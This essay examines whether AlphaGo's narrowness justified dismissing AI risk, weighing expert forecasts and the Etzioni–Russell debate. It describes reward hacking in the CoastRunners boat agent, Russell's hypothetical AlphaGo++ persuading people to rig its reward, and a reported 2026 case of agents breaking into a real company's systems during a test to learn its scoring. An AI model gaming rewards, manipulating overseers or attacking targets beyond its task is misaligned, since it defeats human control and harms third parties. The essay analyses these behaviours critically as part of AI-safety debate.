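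But the point matters even if the anecdotes aren't typical. Suppose experts say "decades away" 95% of the time when a technology is decades away and 50% of the time when it is five years away. Hearing them say so then raises the odds that the technology is decades away, rather than five years, by a factor of only 1.9.

### Forecasts in 2026

Many informed people still think general AI is decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which panelists gave a median chance of 80%. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical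 occupation. The experts' median is 24 years away, about as far off as the minimum Etzioni gave ten years earlier.

But a single median hides a lot of disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warned that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field and that answers change with the wording. It also cited a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously hard mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommended reporting a range for this reason. It summarized the researchers' answers as a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

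Many researchers also still believe that something fundamental is missing, as LeCun did in 2016. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the figure for superintelligence at 69.6%. The sample is too small to represent the field. Playtech's figures add up to 66% of the same researchers saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample, or about 19 people, must therefore have said both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away. These respondents didn't think that needing a breakthrough meant AGI was decades away.

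## Whether a narrow AlphaGo was a reason not to worry about AI risk

Suppose general AI really was decades away when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. People would still have had to decide whether to worry about it, and many writers treated this as the same question. Few of them stated their whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AlphaGo is narrow.
2. Other current AI systems are narrow too.
3. So no current system can threaten humanity.
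4. General AI is far off.
5. So the risk from general AI needs no attention now.

Steps 1 to 3 are about systems that existed in 2016, while steps 4 and 5 are about general AI, which didn't. Even with good evidence for step 4, the conclusion follows only if people can safely ignore a distant danger, and hardly anyone defended that premise.

### How writers moved between the steps

Poggio was in Seoul when AlphaGo won. According to MIT Technology Review, he told a conference in 2017, "And their building is not going up in fire." He was joking, but he was right that AlphaGo was harmless. He also called Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons "just hype". AlphaGo's harmlessness is no evidence either way about that warning, because people who feared general AI and people who didn't would all have expected a Go program to be harmless.

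Poggio said little about timing. He thought it "a bit too ambitious" to believe that anyone could solve the problem of intelligence in the next few weeks or months. This is surely right, but it doesn't rule out a solution within ten years, or even two.

Littman's Scientific American headline mentions the apocalypse, but in the article he never discussed extinction or loss of control. He asked only how people could remain valuable once specialised machines outdid them, and answered that human intelligence keeps extending itself and changing what counts as success. This might reassure someone worried about being useless, but it has no bearing on whether a general AI could kill people.

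Etzioni's view of AI risk was more moderate than his dismissals of AlphaGo suggest. He told Scientific American that fears of AI taking over were "completely overblown" and joked that 100 self-driving cars wouldn't get together and decide to take the White House. He said the existential risks Elon Musk talked about were "decades away if not centuries away". But when the interviewer asked about warnings from scientists, he said "absolutely it's possible" that AI could spell doom for humanity over a thousand years or an indefinite future. He complained that people repeated the warnings without the word "eventually".

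He told Carmichael (2016) something similar in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, where Carmichael's advice to readers was "Step 1: Chill." He thought it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years or more.

So Etzioni accepted that general AI could be catastrophic, and he differed from the people he criticised mainly over timing and priorities. He expected human-level AI to take at least 25 years, but he discussed the danger in terms of 50 years, centuries or a millennium. The difference matters because a researcher who was 30 in 2016 could expect to still be working 25 years later.

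### A program whose world is a board

The strongest argument for taking comfort from AlphaGo is that it had neither the means nor a motive to affect anything outside Go. It could only choose moves, and its training rewarded only winning. It became much stronger at Go without gaining any new way to affect the world. A system can therefore become far better than people at a difficult task without becoming more dangerous.

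This is a good argument about AlphaGo. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) used the problem of *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward instead of earning it, to ask why the argument is true. The name goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward system in their brains, and pressed it until they collapsed, without stopping to eat or drink.

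AlphaGo couldn't do anything similar during training. Its world was a board of 361 points, and it had no way to discover the computer it ran on or the small piece of code that decided who had won. Russell said it couldn't cheat because it was artificially separated from its surroundings and because it was "not very intelligent". The separation was artificial in that the computer and the scoring code were part of the same physical world as the program.

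Russell then imagined a much more intelligent version, which he called AlphaGo++. It would notice that it couldn't explain much from the board alone, such as where the opponent's moves came from. It would work out by experiment how its computer operated and infer that someone had built it. It would try patterns of stones to see whether anyone could interpret them, develop a language, and eventually persuade people to reprogram its reward so that it always got +1.

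Russell called this conclusion "inevitable" for a sufficiently capable machine designed to maximise its reward signal. That is too strong as a prediction about AlphaGo's descendants. Nothing in self-play rewards a Go program for investigating its computer, and even a brilliant machine may be unable to learn much about the outside world from stones on a board. The thought experiment is more useful for showing that AlphaGo was safe partly because it was limited. A general AI would, by definition, lack many of those limits.

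A few pages later, Russell questioned whether AlphaGo had the purpose of winning. Once it finds that every move loses against perfect play, it chooses more or less at random instead of setting a trap for a fallible opponent. Russell preferred to describe it as the result of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. This weakens his own story, because a machine trained with a reward doesn't necessarily pursue the reward itself. But it also weakens the argument from motive, because a system trained on a harmless objective may pursue something else that is harmful.

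Keeping a general AI isolated would also defeat much of the purpose of building one. People wanted AlphaGo to choose moves on a board, but they want general AI to run errands, write software and manage companies. They would have to give it the means to affect the world in ways AlphaGo couldn't.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Etzioni had published his survey of AAAI fellows in an article whose subtitle claimed that "few believe AI is a threat to humanity." Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review that the survey hadn't asked about threats. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated everyone who expected superintelligence to take longer than that as unworried.

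Dafoe and Russell joked that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also pointed out that Bostrom had asked the most-cited AI researchers directly about danger. More than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad. That 15% covers both ordinary bad outcomes and existential catastrophe, so the result doesn't show how many researchers gave catastrophe alone at least a 15% chance.

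Their main point was that Bostrom had never claimed in *Superintelligence* that general AI was near, so evidence that it was far off couldn't refute him. He had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, and he even thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

Dafoe and Russell saw the danger in a powerful optimiser with badly specified objectives. A machine more intelligent than the people who gave it a goal might achieve that goal in ways they didn't foresee and couldn't undo. It would not need to be conscious or malevolent. They wrote that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that nobody had solved it.

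Russell (2022) argued in *If We Succeed* that people can specify exactly what they want on a simulated Go board, but have very little chance of specifying it completely and correctly in the real world. A medical system, for example, would have to take account of what patients, families, doctors and insurers want, and nobody can write all of that down in advance. AlphaGo's good behaviour is weak evidence about how general AI would behave, because Go lacks the difficulty that worried Russell.

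Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions often overlooked AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer who studies nuclear meltdowns isn't overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. This is convincing, since Bostrom also expected enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI.

The other analogy was about confident experts. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell exaggerated when he wrote in *Human Compatible* that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in that time, because the first working reactor came nine years later. The example is also a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong. Still, nine years is a short time to prepare for a technology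 that a leading physicist had considered impossible.

Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said his article's key point was that scientists should assess AI risk using data. He acknowledged that they still differed on many details and wrote that "time will tell". He didn't answer the objection that the argument for worrying never assumed general AI was close, or discuss badly specified objectives.

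His demand for data was reasonable, but his survey covered only dates. The question about objectives could be tested by experiment, and a good example appeared seven weeks later.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. People take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would measure racing well enough and trained the agent to maximise it.

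The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

A boat that circles the lagoon can outscore one that finishes the course. Suppose, for illustration, that the full course has 40 targets worth one point each, and that each ten-second lap of the lagoon earns three points. After 14 laps, or 140 seconds, the circling boat has 42 points and can keep going, while a boat that finishes the course stops at 40.

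DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that helps a system learn by encouraging it before it reaches the final goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are *potential-based*. In simplified form, a potential-based reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ could measure how far along the course the boat is. If the boat gains three points by moving forward, it loses three by returning to where it started, so a full circle earns nothing. The *CoastRunners* targets paid out on every lap and took nothing back.

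Like AlphaGo, the boat agent was a narrow game player in a simulated world. It couldn't hurt anyone, and OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing". But it illustrated the mechanism Dafoe and Russell had described, because it got a high score by doing something its builders didn't want. AlphaGo could not have illustrated this so clearly, because winning was what DeepMind wanted from it.

The boat doesn't show that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe. Its builders could see the problem on a screen, and OpenAI suggested several ways to address it, such as having the agent imitate human players or letting people evaluate its behaviour. These methods have weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledged that an agent that learned a general idea of racing from many games in which driving off the road carries only a small penalty might wrongly conclude that this is also fine where the stakes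 are higher. Russell worried about systems capable enough to get round such corrections, and a boat in a video game could not test whether he was right.

More recent evidence from general AI agents makes it harder to argue that current systems are all like AlphaGo. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The break-in was far from an existential catastrophe, but the agents, unlike the boat, attacked a real target outside their test.

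### Waiting until general AI is closer

Someone could accept everything Dafoe and Russell wrote about objectives and still think the problem could wait. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, listed this objection as "Too Far" and gave two answers. General AI might arrive earlier than expected, and making it safe might take even longer than building it. The second answer can be written as a formula:

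latest safe start = year general AI arrives − years needed to make it safe

The earliest date Etzioni allowed was 2041. If the safety work takes ten years, people could wait until 2031, but if it takes 30, they should have started in 2011. Nobody knew in 2016 how long the work would take, so a forecast of when general AI would arrive couldn't by itself show that it was safe to wait.

Yampolskiy compared people who dismiss AI risk to people who deny climate change, which is unfair to anyone whose doubts are about superintelligence. He partly conceded this, saying that "skepticism" was a reasonable word for doubts about future systems because the evidence for that risk is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist.

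The difficulty of testing is also the best argument for waiting. Researchers in 2016 didn't know what general AI would look like, so they might have solved problems that its eventual design wouldn't have. Someone who prepared for a more powerful AlphaGo, with a clearly defined objective and a tree search, might have had little to offer when language models appeared. This is a good reason not to spend heavily on detailed plans decades in advance, but some questions depend less on the design.

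Russell's work on uncertain objectives is an example. He proposed that a machine should try to satisfy people's preferences without assuming that it knows what they are. In *If We Succeed*, he reported that such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, and often has an incentive to let them. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which is true.

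| Robot's choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the owner decide whether to switch it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good does best by leaving the off switch to its owner, who will use it only if the plan is bad. If the robot were certain that its plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting the owner decide, and would lose something if the owner might make a mistake. The example depends on an owner who knows what is good for them, and a real system would also have to be built to care about what is good for its owner. But the calculation can be done without knowing how general AI would work.

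Russell wrote in 2019 that general AI needed several breakthroughs and was quite unlikely in the next few years. To explain why he worried anyway, he asked readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation emailing to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. Hardly anyone would reply that there was no need to think about it yet. The comparison is a little unfair, because the aliens' arrival is treated as certain and general AI might never come. That is a reason to prepare less for general AI than we would for the aliens, but not a reason to do nothing.

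Engineers might also solve the safety problem on the way to general AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about Etzioni's warning signs, pointed out that anyone who deploys fully self-driving cars and AI doctors must already have solved limited versions of AI safety. The post called it a separate debate whether those solutions would work for general AI. Some probably would, but knowing how to make a car brake reliably for pedestrians is little help in correcting a machine that can anticipate the correction.

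### Whether distant risks distract from present harms

Etzioni's remaining reason for setting existential risk aside was that it shouldn't "distract us from the real issues", such as jobs and weapons. This is an argument about priorities. If time and money are limited, legislators who spend them on superintelligence have less left for biased loan decisions or unemployed drivers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to see how different descriptions of AI risk affected participants' views. Those who had read dramatic warnings remained very concerned about current problems. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that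 public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

This is good evidence that a doomsday headline doesn't make readers forget about discrimination or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about budgets and legislation, because an online participant can worry about two problems at once, while a government that funds one research programme may have less money for another. Etzioni could still be right that work on distant risks sometimes takes resources from work on present harms, but he would need to show this with evidence about where the money and time went, not with AlphaGo's narrowness.

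The two kinds of problem also overlap. *Human Compatible* describes social media systems that maximise the chance that a user clicks. Russell argued that such a system can succeed by making people's tastes more predictable, and that this pushes some of them towards extreme politics. He even blamed these systems for a resurgence of fascism, a huge claim about a contested question. But his example does show that narrowness alone doesn't make a system safe, because a narrow program can do a great deal of harm if it affects billions of people.

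Etzioni's example of a present harm has the same structure. He told *Scientific American* that a bank's loan program could discriminate even if it had no information about race or gender, because it could use postcodes as a substitute. The bank wants its program to be both accurate and fair, but has specified only accuracy. Etzioni proposed "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI systems to make sure they obeyed the law and behaved ethically as they changed. He thought that only trivial ones, if any, existed in 2016, and he had already asked researchers to start building better ones.
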